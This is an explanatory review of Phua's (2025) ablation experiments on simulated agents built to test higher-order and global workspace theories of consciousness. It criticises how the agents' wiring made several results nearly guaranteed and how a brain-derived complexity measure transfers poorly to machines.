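A few researchers have used ablation to study theories of consciousness. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small simulated agents with parts modelled on higher-order theories and global workspace theory, then disabled those parts. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a shared system with limited capacity makes it available to many other processes. Phua states that the agents are not conscious and that the experiments concern what the parts do, not whether the agents have any experience.

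In the test of higher-order theories, an agent saw an unclear cue, reported which of two cues it was, and in half of the trials gave its confidence. One part of the agent, the self-model, summarised its other internal states. Phua removed the self-model from 20 separately trained agents. Their average accuracy barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.2%, but their confidence no longer indicated whether a decision was correct. Before the removal, agents were more confident in a randomly chosen correct decision than in a randomly chosen incorrect one about 92% of the time. Afterwards this fell to 50%, because the agents gave nearly the same confidence every time.

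Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can often guess correctly about things they say they can't see. But the agent's design largely guaranteed that removing the self-model would disrupt the confidence ratings without affecting the answers. The part that produced the ratings received input only from the self-model, and the part that chose the answers didn't use the self-model at all. The test would have been more informative if the agents could have learned to rate their confidence with or without the self-model and had come to depend on it.

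Phua also predicted a double dissociation, but the results don't show one. That would require another removal that lowered accuracy but left confidence informative. When Phua disabled the shared workspace and left the self-model intact, confidence also fell to chance.

The test of global workspace theory was a delay task in which agents saw two cues, moved around an empty room, and later had to report one cue and then the other. The workspace had four slots for storing information. With all four, the agents got both reports right in 99.5% of episodes. This fell to 28.1% with two slots and to zero with none.

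This is not clear evidence that the workspace stores the cues, because Phua had wired the agents so that information about the cues could enter only through the workspace. An agent without a workspace therefore could not receive the cues and would have failed even without a delay. Phua's other agents confirm this. One had no workspace but had a recurrent network that could have stored the cues, and it did about as badly as an agent with no memory because it had never received them. The drop with two slots is also ambiguous, because Phua reduced the slots after training, when the rest of the network had already learned to read four.

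In a third experiment, Phua added noise to the workspace. Noise at only 4% of the normal signal strength reduced the accuracy of agents with a workspace but no self-model to 75%. Agents trained with a self-model stayed above 75% even when the noise was at 50%. They remained just as robust by this measure when Phua switched the self-model off, so something about how they had been built or trained must have made the difference. Without this ablation, comparing the two kinds of agent could have led readers to credit the self-model by mistake.

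Phua also tried a measure adapted from research on patients, in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. The response is usually more complex when people are awake than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. In Phua's version, the agents with a workspace scored 0.33, the recurrent agents without one scored 0.78, and the agents with no memory scored 0.84. If the score were a sign of consciousness, the agents with no memory would rank highest. Phua suggests that the workspace made the agents' activity more repetitive, and warns against carrying the measure over from brains to machines. Researchers can check the measure in people against what patients say when they wake up, but they can't do this with the agents.
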